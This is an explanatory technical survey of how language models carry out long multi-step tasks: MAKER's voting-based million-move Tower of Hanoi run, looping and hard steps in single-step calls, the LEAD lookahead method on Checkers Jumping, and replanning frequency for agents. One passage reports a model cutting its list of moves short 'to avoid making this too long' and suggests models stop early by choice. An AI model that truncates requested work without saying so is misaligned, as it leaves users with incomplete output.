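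Pushkin and Abbé use a related method for difficult moves in Checkers Jumping. Their model writes eight moves ahead, and the program chooses one move at a time by vote. In the worst case, the model generates eight moves for each one chosen, which takes much more computation, but not exponentially more.

The formula also assumes that p does not depend on m, which may not be true. The best chunk size therefore has to come from experiments.

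### The twenty-disk run

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, with k = 3 and a limit of 750 tokens per response. For each step, the program requested at least three responses in parallel. It sampled the first at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token, and the rest at 0.1, which allows a little variation.

The run produced all 1,048,575 moves without error. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each step. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved the puzzle with the same samples.

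Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. If every step had an error rate of one in a thousand, a vote that long would essentially never happen. The winner led by exactly three at the end, so it had at most ten of the eighteen votes, which means the model was wrong on this step almost as often as it was right.

At this step, disk 1 had just moved to peg 0, peg 1 held only disk 13, and the list for peg 2 ran from disk 14 at the bottom to disk 2 at the top. The right move puts disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong sample responses, the model read the list for peg 2 from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these responses then wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the list and others at the end, so the same wrong move counted as two different answers. If the program had voted on the move alone, the wrong answer would have had more votes.

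Both versions of the wrong answer are illegal because they put disk 13 on the smaller disk 2. A few lines of code comparing disk sizes would have rejected them without a vote.

### Estimating errors and costs in advance

A trial run of a million steps would have been expensive, so Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on random steps. They could test steps in any order because the strategy determines the right answer at each one. Accuracy varied widely between models, but each model's error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, as the formula for k requires.

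They then combined error rates, token prices and response lengths to project the cost of a 95% chance of success. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest error rate and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost, thousands of dollars less than the others. The openly published gpt-oss-20B had an even lower projected cost. They chose GPT-4.1 mini because they needed to make millions of calls, and OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one that hosted the open models.

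The formula shows why the most accurate model wasn't the cheapest to use. A margin of three votes is enough at any error rate up to about 0.36%, and a margin of two becomes enough only at about 0.02%, so lowering the error rate between those two points saves hardly any votes. An expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because it would still have had to produce over a million responses.

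Meyerson and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the lowest c/p, the price of a step divided by the model's accuracy. This shortcut works for comparing accurate models but understates the cost of weak ones. If a model with 60% accuracy and one with 99% accuracy have the same price per step, c/p is 1.65 times as high for the weaker model. The full calculation makes the weaker model roughly 50 times as expensive, because it needs a margin of 42 and about 210 votes per step, while the stronger one needs about four votes.

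### What discarding suspect responses does

Meyerson and colleagues call the discarding step red-flagging. They had noticed in early tests that a confused model tends to write long responses and break the answer format, so these signs might identify wrong answers before the vote. At step 539,011, for example, the model treated disk 2 as free to move even though disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves, when according to the instructions there should have been only one. It kept returning to this contradiction until the response reached the 2,048-token limit, partway through writing out the arrangement.

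To measure the effect, they allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens in the first two rounds of the full run and compared different cutoffs afterward. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten. But so few responses were that long that discarding them barely changed the overall error rate and did not change the k required.

The larger benefit of discarding suspect responses was a drop in errors that samples share. The voting formula assumes that samples of the same step go wrong independently. At an error rate of one in a thousand, both of the first two votes would then be wrong on about one step in the whole puzzle. The actual number was much higher when long responses were counted, especially with a more forgiving parser that repaired badly formatted answers. A strict parser and a lower token limit reduced it. It therefore makes sense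 to discard a badly formatted answer even when a program could repair it.

An earlier check had missed this problem. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. That rules out widespread shared errors, but 10,000 steps are too few to find rare ones like the one at step 10,241.

If a fraction v of responses survive, the program needs 1/v times as many samples, so discarding one in twenty adds about 5%. Discarding doesn't catch every wrong answer. Those at step 10,241 were well formatted, so the parser accepted them, and only the vote kept them out. A length limit also suits Tower of Hanoi because every move takes about the same amount of work. In a task where some steps need much longer reasoning than others, the same limit could discard careful answers to those steps.

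### Why voting barely helped with the running sum

Sinha and colleagues tried voting on their running-sum task and found only marginal gains. They had Gemma3-12B answer without writing out its reasoning. At each turn, they sampled several answers and kept the most common one, using about as many tokens in total as one chain-of-thought response. The model lasted slightly longer with voting than without it when given one word per turn. Voting also helped a little with two words per turn, but it still fell far short of chain-of-thought prompting. They concluded that extra samples cannot replace longer reasoning in long tasks.

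This looks like a contradiction of MAKER, but the votes were of very different kinds.

| | Tower of Hanoi with MAKER | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps in the prompt | Only the previous move | All of them, including mistakes |
| Working before each answer | Yes, usually a few hundred tokens | None |
| What each vote is for | A move and the new arrangement | The new total |
| Rule for winning | A lead of three | The most votes |

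The difference in written reasoning probably explains the result with two words per turn. In MAKER, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a short chain of thought before every answer, while Gemma had to look up two numbers and add both to the total at once. Sinha and colleagues report that every Qwen3 and Gemma3 model they tested failed at this without written reasoning, and voting doesn't help when most samples are wrong.

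With one word per turn, Gemma could do the step. But all samples for a later turn shared the same history, and resampling does not remove the mistakes in it. If errors were independent, requiring a lead of three votes would extend the 50% horizon of a model with 95% accuracy per step from about 14 steps to about 4,800. The actual gain was minimal, so the samples were probably making many of the same errors, although simple majority voting is also somewhat weaker than requiring a lead.

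The two experiments also tested different things. Sinha and colleagues compared many short answers with one reasoned answer, using the same total number of tokens, and the reasoned answer did clearly better. Meyerson and colleagues had the model reason before every vote and used repeated votes to remove the rare mistakes that remained. A direct test would combine the two by voting on the running sum, with each call showing the model only the last total and letting it write out its working.

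### What MAKER was given

Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so MAKER did not have to work one out. The researchers also decided in advance that one move was one step. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the system as carrying out a known plan and names idea generation, planning and verification as the next tasks to divide up.

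The strategy is also simple enough that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly at almost no cost. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that the same models that fail to write out all the moves can write such a program. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted a clean test of whether model calls can be made reliable over a million steps. The run is good evidence that they can, but it doesn't justify using a language model for a task that ordinary code can do.

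Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that real tasks don't come already divided into steps, and that MAKER gets its reliability by brute force, using many samples without learning from experience. They propose a system of 4,096 small agents that starts with easy steps, moves on to harder ones and passes uncertain cases to a stronger model. According to their preliminary results, this training can reduce the number of samples by 40 to 70%. MAKER's twenty-disk run leaves less room for savings, because it used little more than three samples on most steps. A 70% cut would leave fewer than one per step, which is possible only if the system also merges steps.

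The objection about step boundaries is harder to answer. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt with multiplication of five-digit and six-digit numbers. Some calls propose how to split a problem into two simpler ones and how to combine the results. To multiply 48,213 by 60,715, for example, a call could suggest multiplying by 60,000 and by 715 and adding the products. Other calls vote on the proposals, and the program splits the parts in the same way, up to a depth of five. Further calls solve the smallest parts, and the program combines the results with more voting.

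Two good ways to split a problem may share no wording, so this version can't rely on matching answers. It collects 2k − 1 candidates, and voting calls choose among them until one has k votes. Every call used GPT-4.1 mini. As k increased, accuracy rose to 100% on five-digit problems and 95% on six-digit ones. This shows that a model can find the steps itself, at least where it has probably seen the standard method many times in training. The evidence is weaker for tasks with no known good way to divide the work.

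### Voting on another puzzle

In a 2026 follow-up, Pushkin and Abbé tested the same voting rule on Checkers Jumping, where steps are less uniform. They gave reasoning models the strategy and asked for one step per call, with and without requiring a lead of three votes. The puzzle takes 143 moves with eleven checkers of each color, and o4-mini solved it in 14% of runs without voting and 76% with it. With fifteen of each color, the puzzle takes 255 moves, and voting raised Qwen3-235B-Thinking's success rate from 0% to 94%.

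These are large gains, but the first is smaller than the formula predicts. A success rate of 14% over 143 moves implies an average accuracy of about 98.6% per step. If every step had that accuracy, voting with a lead of three should have produced a perfect run more than 99.9% of the time, but it did so only 76% of the time. The errors must therefore have been concentrated on certain steps. With thirteen checkers of each color, o4-mini failed in every run, with or without voting, because most of its samples were wrong on a few steps.

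MAKER's formulas use one value of p, the per-step accuracy, for the whole task, and an average can hide steps with low accuracy. If accuracy varies between steps, testing a sample would have to reveal the lowest accuracy as well as the average, and a sample can easily miss a few bad steps among thousands.

Where a reliable check exists, it avoids this problem and costs less. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyzes systems in which model calls propose parts of a solution and verifiers test them. In its theory, calls and verifiers can fail to give an answer, but any answer that gets through is correct. A failed attempt therefore only leaves a gap, which the system can fill by trying again or by working out the missing part from related parts of the task. The theory doesn't cover confident mistakes or shared errors, which are the errors that make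 voting difficult.

If a check rejects every wrong answer, the program can stop at the first right one, which takes 1/p samples on average when each sample is right with probability p. At p = 0.9 that is 1.1 samples per step, compared with the 10 votes per step that MAKER would need for the twenty-disk puzzle. At p = 0.4 it is 2.5 samples per step, while voting would usually choose the wrong answer if the wrong samples all agreed.

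## When single-step calls fail: hard steps and repeated loops

A loop of single-step calls can fail in two ways that voting does not fix. The run can keep returning to the same arrangements, or it can reach a hard step, which the model gets wrong in most samples. Researchers documented both failures while following up on a dispute about whole-task calls.

### The dispute over whole-task calls

In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models collapse on larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) almost every time, but from eight disks (255 moves) it failed completely. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time would still solve eight in about 66% of attempts if its error rate per move stayed the same, so individual moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

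Putting a solution procedure in the prompt made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. But neither procedure was easy to follow. The Tower of Hanoi procedure was recursive, so a model had to keep track of several unfinished subproblems at once. The Checkers Jumping procedure was a search that tried every legal move and backed up from dead ends.

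*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributes the failures to output limits. One model stopped partway through its list of moves and wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full list for at most twelve disks. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models did very well on fifteen disks, although the trials were too few to give reliable figures.

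According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke full of errors. Its argument about output limits still needs an answer because other researchers had taken it up. A revised version of the reply concedes that the collapse came well before twelve disks and suggests that models stop early by choice.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the lists contain wrong moves, and that these come early. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves, roughly 1,000 tokens into the list. Stopping early doesn't explain these errors, because it would leave a list that is correct but too short. Random sampling doesn't explain them either, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling but collapsed at that size at temperature 0.

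Output length could still contribute to the collapse indirectly. Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted in The Decoder, considers this a sensible response to a task with thousands of error-prone steps. If models reason less when a task requires a very long answer, they could make mistakes in the early moves. Splitting the task would then help, because no single response would have to be long.

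### Splitting the task without a strategy

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model. Each call gave the current arrangement of disks and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next call continued from the resulting arrangement. They tested three to ten disks, with ten attempts at each size. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, close to where other models had failed in whole-task calls, so the length of the answer was not the only problem.

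Their results on River Crossing also suggest that length is not the main difficulty. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues had originally included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which Lawsen pointed out have no solution. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across. This takes 197 crossings if two pairs cross each time and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini had the most trouble with only five pairs and a boat for three, where very few routes work.

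Tower of Hanoi also has a regular pattern, but it is hard to see from the middle of the puzzle. The prompts that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues adapted give the rules and a solved three-disk example, without a general procedure. To continue from an arbitrary arrangement, a model has to work out something like the following:

1. Start with the largest disk, and take the goal peg as the target.
2. If the disk is already on the target peg, go to the next smaller disk and keep the same target.
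3. If it isn't, note that this disk has to move to the target. The smaller disks must first get out of its way, so their target is the remaining peg.
4. After the smallest disk, make the last move noted.

After 399 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle, disk 10 has to go to peg 2, so the smaller disks belong on peg 1. Disks 9 and 8 are already there. Disk 7 isn't, so the target for disks smaller than 7 becomes peg 2. Disk 6 isn't on peg 2, so the next target is peg 1. Disk 5 isn't on peg 1, and disks 4 to 1 are all out of the way on peg 2, so the next move is disk 5 to peg 1. This takes ten checks for ten disks, and one mistake changes every later target. The procedure in the twenty-disk run needs only the previous move and the top disks. Without such a procedure, each step may get harder as disks are added, even when the model has to produce only a few moves.

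Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two instances of the model take turns. Each received the other's latest moves, inferred the current arrangement from them and proposed the next few. This did worse, with problems starting at four disks. The models made mostly legal moves but went back and forth between arrangements without getting closer to the goal. The setups differ in more than the number of models, because each model in the dialogue also had to work out the arrangement itself.

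### Loops with the full history in view

The clearest evidence of loops comes from Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without built-in reasoning, to a Tower of Hanoi simulator. The models worked in full-history single-step calls, making one move per tool call with all earlier moves in the prompt. The simulator kept the state, blocked illegal moves and returned the new arrangement.

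Both models collapsed at fewer disks with single-step calls than when they wrote the whole solution in one response. The single-step calls should have been easier, because the models no longer had to track the disks or avoid illegal moves. But they kept returning to arrangements they had already visited. With eight disks, they followed about 40% of these returns by repeating a sequence of moves they had already made from that arrangement.

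The history in the prompt showed the loop, but the models didn't use it to get out. The history may even have done harm, since self-conditioning can make a model continue a pattern of its own mistakes. State-only calls can loop too, as they did after the legal but wrong move 400 in the ten-disk example.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and of a player who picks legal moves at random. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices differed more from both. The researchers take this as a sign that the models follow fixed patterns instead of reasoning about the position. But a model caught in a loop also differs from both players, because it makes the same wrong move each time it reaches the same arrangement. The comparison therefore adds little to the finding that the models loop.

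Another explanation they offer is that solved puzzles are common in training data. A model that writes the whole list may be partly reproducing a solution it has seen, which is harder to do one move at a time. If so, whole-task calls have an advantage on famous puzzles that they would not have on new tasks.

Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact size at which each model collapsed could be partly luck. The models are also now old, and the single-step test did not include reasoning versions.

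### Why the million-step run succeeded

These results seem hard to reconcile with the error-free run on twenty disks. The experiments differed in at least four ways.

| Experiment | Strategy in the prompt | Information about the run | Voting | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, one model | No | Current arrangement | No | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consistent failure from about 8 disks |
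| Su and colleagues | No | Current arrangement and all earlier moves | No | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 | Collapse at fewer disks than in whole-task calls |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | Current arrangement and previous move | Lead of three | GPT-4.1 mini | 20 disks without an error |

Voting was necessary for a million moves, but a lack of voting can't explain failures at eight disks. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on about one step in a thousand before any vote, and at that rate it would complete all 255 moves without an error in about 77% of runs.

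A better model is an unlikely explanation too, because Gemini 2.5 Pro has built-in reasoning and GPT-4.1 mini doesn't. Meyerson and colleagues compared models separately and found that some small ones did about as well as more advanced reasoning models.

Sinha and colleagues tested the amount of history separately, on a running-sum task, and the model kept going for longer when it saw only the most recent turns. None of these experiments compares single-step calls for Tower of Hanoi that differ only in how much history they include. History can't explain why Gemini failed, because its calls started from the current arrangement.

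That leaves the strategy as the most likely explanation for Gemini's failures, and perhaps for part of Su and colleagues' result. Nobody in these experiments tested this explanation with single-step calls. Shojaee and colleagues supplied a procedure only in whole-task calls, where it didn't help, but their recursive procedure would be a poor guide for a single move. A direct test would give Gemini the short procedure from the twenty-disk run and change nothing else.

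### Whole-task calls, restarts and state-only calls

Pushkin and Abbé kept the strategy the same and varied how much of the task each call covered. They tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. Every prompt included an optimal strategy, and every response had to give each move and the resulting state. The models could not use code or other tools. Besides whole-task calls and state-only calls, they tested restarts, in which the model completed as many steps as it could in one response and decided when to stop. The program then put the last state into a new prompt, without the history.

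State-only calls generally did best on both puzzles. They had an advantage over restarts even though both methods discard the history between calls. With restarts, however, a response can still contain many steps, and the model's earlier work builds up until the response ends. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that separating the steps matters more than keeping the context short.

GPT-5.2 was an exception, doing better with restarts than with state-only calls at larger sizes. The distribution of its errors explains this result, which suggests that extra steps in a response can do more than distract the model.

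### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

Pushkin and Abbé sampled each step many times to find its error rate. In Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini was wrong in at most 8% of samples on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had an error rate near zero, but a few had rates above 50%. These hard steps appeared for o4-mini starting at twelve checkers of each color and for GPT-5.2 at fifteen.

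When o4-mini failed at Checkers Jumping, it had usually found the right move but written the new board incorrectly. With thirteen checkers of each color, the board is a list of 27 symbols, often with a long row of identical letters. On o4-mini's hardest steps, a red checker was about to join a long row of red checkers, and the model left one out, making the board too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long row of blue ones, making the board too long. Transformers are known to struggle to copy long runs of the same symbol. Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because each disk has its own number. Most of o4-mini's errors in that puzzle were wrong moves.

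To confirm this, Pushkin and Abbé tested o4-mini on the two halves of a step separately, finding the move and carrying out a given move, and took the majority answer of 32 samples. The model was about as accurate on the full step as on carrying out a given move, so the difficulty was in rewriting the board.

These steps are therefore hard because of how the prompt represents the board. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the cells, but leave testing this to future work. An ordinary program could go further, using a one-line check to discard any board with the wrong number of cells before the vote. It could also apply the move itself, so the model would never have to copy the board. Pushkin and Abbé ruled out such help because they wanted to measure what the models can do alone. Their voting baseline also left out MAKER's step of discarding badly formed responses, so its failures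 don't show that the complete MAKER system would have failed here. A check like the cell count would not be available on tasks where errors leave no such visible sign.

Different models mostly made errors on different steps. Pushkin and Abbé measured this at thirteen checkers of each color with the total variation distance, which is 0 if two models' errors are spread over the steps in the same proportions and 1 if they never fall on the same steps. The distance was much larger between models than between repeated measurements of the same model.

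This suggests letting several models vote together. Suppose one model is right on a step in 10% of samples and another in 95%. Drawing votes equally from both gives 52.5% right answers. If all the wrong answers are the same, a vote that requires a lead of three would choose correctly only 57% of the time. Adding a third model that is right in 95% of samples raises this to 89%. A mixture can help, but only if most of its models usually get the step right.

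### Why voting selects the error

When most samples of a step contain the same error, a larger required lead makes that error more likely to win. If 60% of samples are wrong in the same way, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three, but only 1.7% with a required lead of ten.

A state-only loop can't recover afterward. The next call receives the wrong board with no sign of the error, and a board with a missing checker can't lead to the correct final position. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

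The table gives the percentage of runs that solved Checkers Jumping. Voting required a lead of three votes. LEAD is Pushkin and Abbé's own method.

| Model | Checkers of each color | Moves | State-only calls | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
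| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2's success depended little on the number of moves. The model nearly always solved the puzzle with fourteen or sixteen checkers of each color, usually failed with thirteen, and always failed with fifteen or seventeen. If every step had the same error rate, success would fall steadily as the puzzle got longer.

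### LEAD: looking ahead from recent states

LEAD, short for Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition, uses ordinary single-step calls where the samples agree and does more work where they don't. For Checkers Jumping with n checkers of each color, it decides a step as follows:

1. The program samples n answers to the single step.
2. If they are all the same, it records that answer and goes on to the next step.
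3. If any differ, it asks for forecasts of the next eight moves and boards. One forecast starts from the current board and another from the board one step earlier.
4. The earlier forecast has to begin with the step the program has already recorded. If it doesn't, the program discards it and samples another.
5. Each forecast counts as one vote on the undecided step. The program keeps sampling until one answer leads by at least three.

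A forecast could be more accurate than a single-step answer for two reasons. The model may run into a contradiction while writing out later boards and then correct the earlier mistake. The forecast from the earlier board also reaches the hard step mid-response, after at least one correct step.

The second effect was very strong in GPT-5.2. On its hardest step with fifteen checkers of each color, forecasts that started at that step got it right 50% of the time. Forecasts that started one step earlier got it right 74% of the time, and those that started two steps earlier always did. This also explains why restarts worked better for GPT-5.2. With restarts, the model can begin at an easier board and reach the hard step later in the response, while with state-only calls the hard step always comes first.

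These figures show why LEAD discards forecasts that don't match the recorded step. Forecasts from one step earlier were right 74% of the time on both their first step and the next. Nearly all the errors must therefore have happened on the first step, so a forecast that gets it right almost always gets the hard step right too. After the program discards the others, each round contains one vote that is right half the time and one that is almost always right. The two votes either cancel out or both go to the right answer, so the error has almost no chance of winning. Without this filter, the error would win about one time in nine, assuming all wrong forecasts agree.

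### What each part of LEAD contributes

Pushkin and Abbé removed one part of LEAD at a time. Without lookahead, forecasts stopped at the undecided step. Without combined starting points, every forecast started from the current board. The figures are percentage success rates on Checkers Jumping.

| Version | o4-mini, 12 of each color | o4-mini, 13 | GPT-5.2, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LEAD | 56 | 76 | 100 |
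| Without lookahead | 32 | 28 | 32 |
| Without discarding mismatched forecasts | 64 | 52 | 80 |
| Without combining starting points | 4 | 0 | 60 |

Combining starting points mattered most for o4-mini, which almost never succeeded without it. Pushkin and Abbé say that removing any part reduces performance, but in the table, o4-mini did slightly better with twelve checkers of each color when the program kept mismatched forecasts. The difference is only four runs out of 50, so it may be due to chance.

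They also tried forecasts from the three most recent boards instead of two. For GPT-5.2 with fifteen checkers of each color, this fully made up for removing lookahead, raising success from 32% to 100%. That fits the measurements on its hardest step, where starting two steps earlier was enough. With thirteen of each color, o4-mini still succeeded only 24% of the time without lookahead, so it also needed the later moves. With all parts in place, the third board made little difference, and o4-mini succeeded 84% of the time instead of 76%.

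LEAD can also do worse than voting. With fourteen checkers of each color, Qwen solved the puzzle in every run with voting but in only 84% of runs with LEAD. Forecasting eight moves is harder than making one, and o4-mini's forecasts were slightly less accurate than its single-step answers on easy steps. On a puzzle without hard steps, lookahead may therefore add errors as well as using many more tokens.

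Its other weakness is that it looks ahead only when samples disagree. If a model makes the same mistake in 95% of samples, seventeen samples will all agree on it 42% of the time, and the program will record the error without making a forecast. This problem would have brought LEAD's success close to zero for GPT-5.2 with seventeen checkers of each color and for Qwen with sixteen. For those two cases, Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of samples to 70, which lowers the chance of a unanimous error in the 95% example to about 3%. To save computation, they drew the samples from a fixed pool of 70 answers per step. The runs behind the 80% and 60% success rates therefore shared many answers, which makes those rates less certain than the others.

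## How many actions an agent should decide per call

In the puzzles so far, every legal move has a known result. An agent that edits a spreadsheet or controls a robot can't be sure what an action will do until it tries it, because a web page may not load or a gripper may close on nothing. The number of actions per call therefore also determines how often the agent sees the results of its actions.

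### Open loop, closed loop and the compromise between them

A system runs in open loop if it carries out a plan without looking at the results, and in closed loop if it chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the open-loop case as π(aₜ | o₀), where every action aₜ depends only on the first observation, o₀. In a closed loop, an action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

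Making more calls doesn't by itself give an agent feedback from its environment. In the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi run, the program made over a million calls but never compared the model's arrangements with an actual set of disks. This worked because the rules determine the result of every move. An agent's calls have to include new observations, such as screenshots, or the extra calls will only build on the model's own assumptions.

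Control engineers often use a compromise called model predictive control. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few, observes the result and plans again. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models and calls the number of actions carried out before the next plan the control horizon. Language models typically plan the whole remaining task each time, even if the robot will carry out only the first two actions.

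Suppose a robot has to fetch a box from a storeroom, and the model plans five actions: go to the storeroom, open the door, pick up the box, carry it to the front desk and put it down. The door turns out to be locked, and the key is at the desk. A correct plan from that point also has five actions: fetch the key, unlock the door, and then do the last three actions of the original plan.

| When the model looks and plans again | Calls | Actions carried out | Result |
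|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 5 | No box, and three pointless actions after the door |
| After every three actions | 3 | 8 | Box delivered, after one grab at a closed door |
| After every two actions | 4 | 7 | Box delivered |
| After every action | 7 | 7 | Box delivered |
| Only after an action fails | 2 | 7 | Box delivered |

Replanning only after a failure works best here, but the program has to recognize the failure. A door that stays shut is easy to detect, but if the robot picked up the wrong box, every action would succeed and the program would never request a new plan.

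### Whole plans against one action at a time

Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, compared four ways of prompting on the same tasks. PDDL is a formal language for describing planning problems, such as delivering packages by truck and plane. Each description lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the conditions under which each action is possible. The researchers translated these descriptions into English and gave them to a language model. The later version of the study, described here, used GPT-4o.

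In two of the four methods, the model wrote a complete plan in one call, either with or without thoughts between the actions. In the other two, it chose one action per call, again with or without thoughts, and saw all earlier steps and their results. The single-step method with thoughts was ReAct, developed by Yao and colleagues, in which the model writes a thought before each action. Nguyen and Shareghi (2024) explain in *One STEP at a time* that these thoughts let the model plan, handle exceptions and seek more information as it goes.

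The table shows how many of 260 small tasks each method solved, averaged over five runs.

| | Without written thoughts | With written thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in one call | 100 | 125 |
| One action per call | 174 | 194 (ReAct) |

Agents solved about 70 more tasks when they chose a single action per call instead of planning the whole task, with or without written thoughts. Adding written thoughts increased the number of solved tasks by 20 to 25 under either method. On 80 larger tasks, however, written thoughts lowered the score for whole plans from 29 to 17 but raised the score for single actions from 55 to 66.

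However, the single-step methods also had feedback. After each action, a simulator reported the result or explained why the action was impossible, for example because the truck was somewhere else. The model could then try something different, and it could ask for the current state. A model that wrote a whole plan had no chance to revise it. The gain of 70 tasks therefore combines the effects of separate calls and feedback. A fairer test would have returned the error message to the whole-plan model and asked for a revised plan.

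Feedback doesn't guarantee success either. Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi agents also had a simulator, and they still went around in loops.

Nguyen and Shareghi call the two approaches "plan-from-the-start" and "plan-on-the-go". They object to the first because a plan made before any contact with the environment can contain unrealistic subtasks. Their own system, which falls between the two, uses one call to choose the next subtask and further calls to choose actions until that subtask is finished or needs changing. This gives the agent a longer-term aim without fixing every action in advance.

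### How often to make a new plan

Wang, Karnik and colleagues tested newer models on a simulated robot arm that sorted objects, for example by putting fruit on a plate and everything else in a basket. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on four tasks, with 50 starting arrangements for each of the 12 combinations of model and task.

An open-loop planner made one plan, while a closed-loop planner started from the same plan but could replan if an action failed. The closed-loop planner placed all the objects successfully more often in all 12 combinations, by 21.7% on average, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Nothing in these scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the benefit came from correcting failed placements rather than reacting to other changes in the scene.

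Replanning more often had a less certain effect. The researchers compared replanning after every two actions, halfway through the task, and only after a full task's worth of actions. Replanning every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those results were statistically significant. They conclude that replanning more often is not meaningfully better, because each new plan can introduce a mistake as well as correct one.

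That conclusion may be slightly too strong. If the three intervals were equally good, the shortest would come first in 10 or more of the 12 combinations by chance only about once in 1,800 tries. The combinations share tasks and models, so they are not fully independent. The pattern still suggests that the shortest interval has a small advantage, but 50 trials per combination are too few to confirm it.

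The contents of the replanning prompt had a clearer effect. Including the previous plan and a note of which actions had succeeded improved completion in 21 of 24 comparisons. Without the previous plan, some combinations of task and model failed almost entirely. A state-only call for this kind of task should therefore include the current plan in the state. However, showing the model its plan also made it less likely to correct logical mistakes in that plan.

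*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) varied how often agents planned without changing the number of calls. Every agent chose one action per call, but some wrote a new plan before each action, some every two, four, eight or more actions, and some never. The tests were a search through a partly hidden graph and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, Llama 3.3 70B did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the graph search, the agent that planned before every action backtracked most often.

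They explain this with a comparison of costs and benefits. A new plan is worth making if

E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

V is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the plan, and E averages over the plans the model might write. The first two penalties are for the text and the time that planning takes. The third is for changing course too often, as when an agent walks halfway to one goal, turns toward another and then turns back.

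Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because models tended to plan either every time or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger 70B model replanned every 2 to 12 steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded success in the game and penalized planning text. The small model slightly outscored the untrained 70B model, 0.387 to 0.379. Both stages were necessary. With reinforcement learning alone, the planning agent did worse than one that never planned. These models had no built-in reasoning, so the result doesn't show the best interval for a reasoning model.

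Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, varied the number of actions per call. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on Sokoban, a grid game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. They then tested the model on Sokoban and on a grid game it hadn't been trained on, Frozen Lake, in which a move can slip in a random direction. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

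| Most actions allowed per call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12 | 16 | 20 | 27 | 28 | 34 | 22 |
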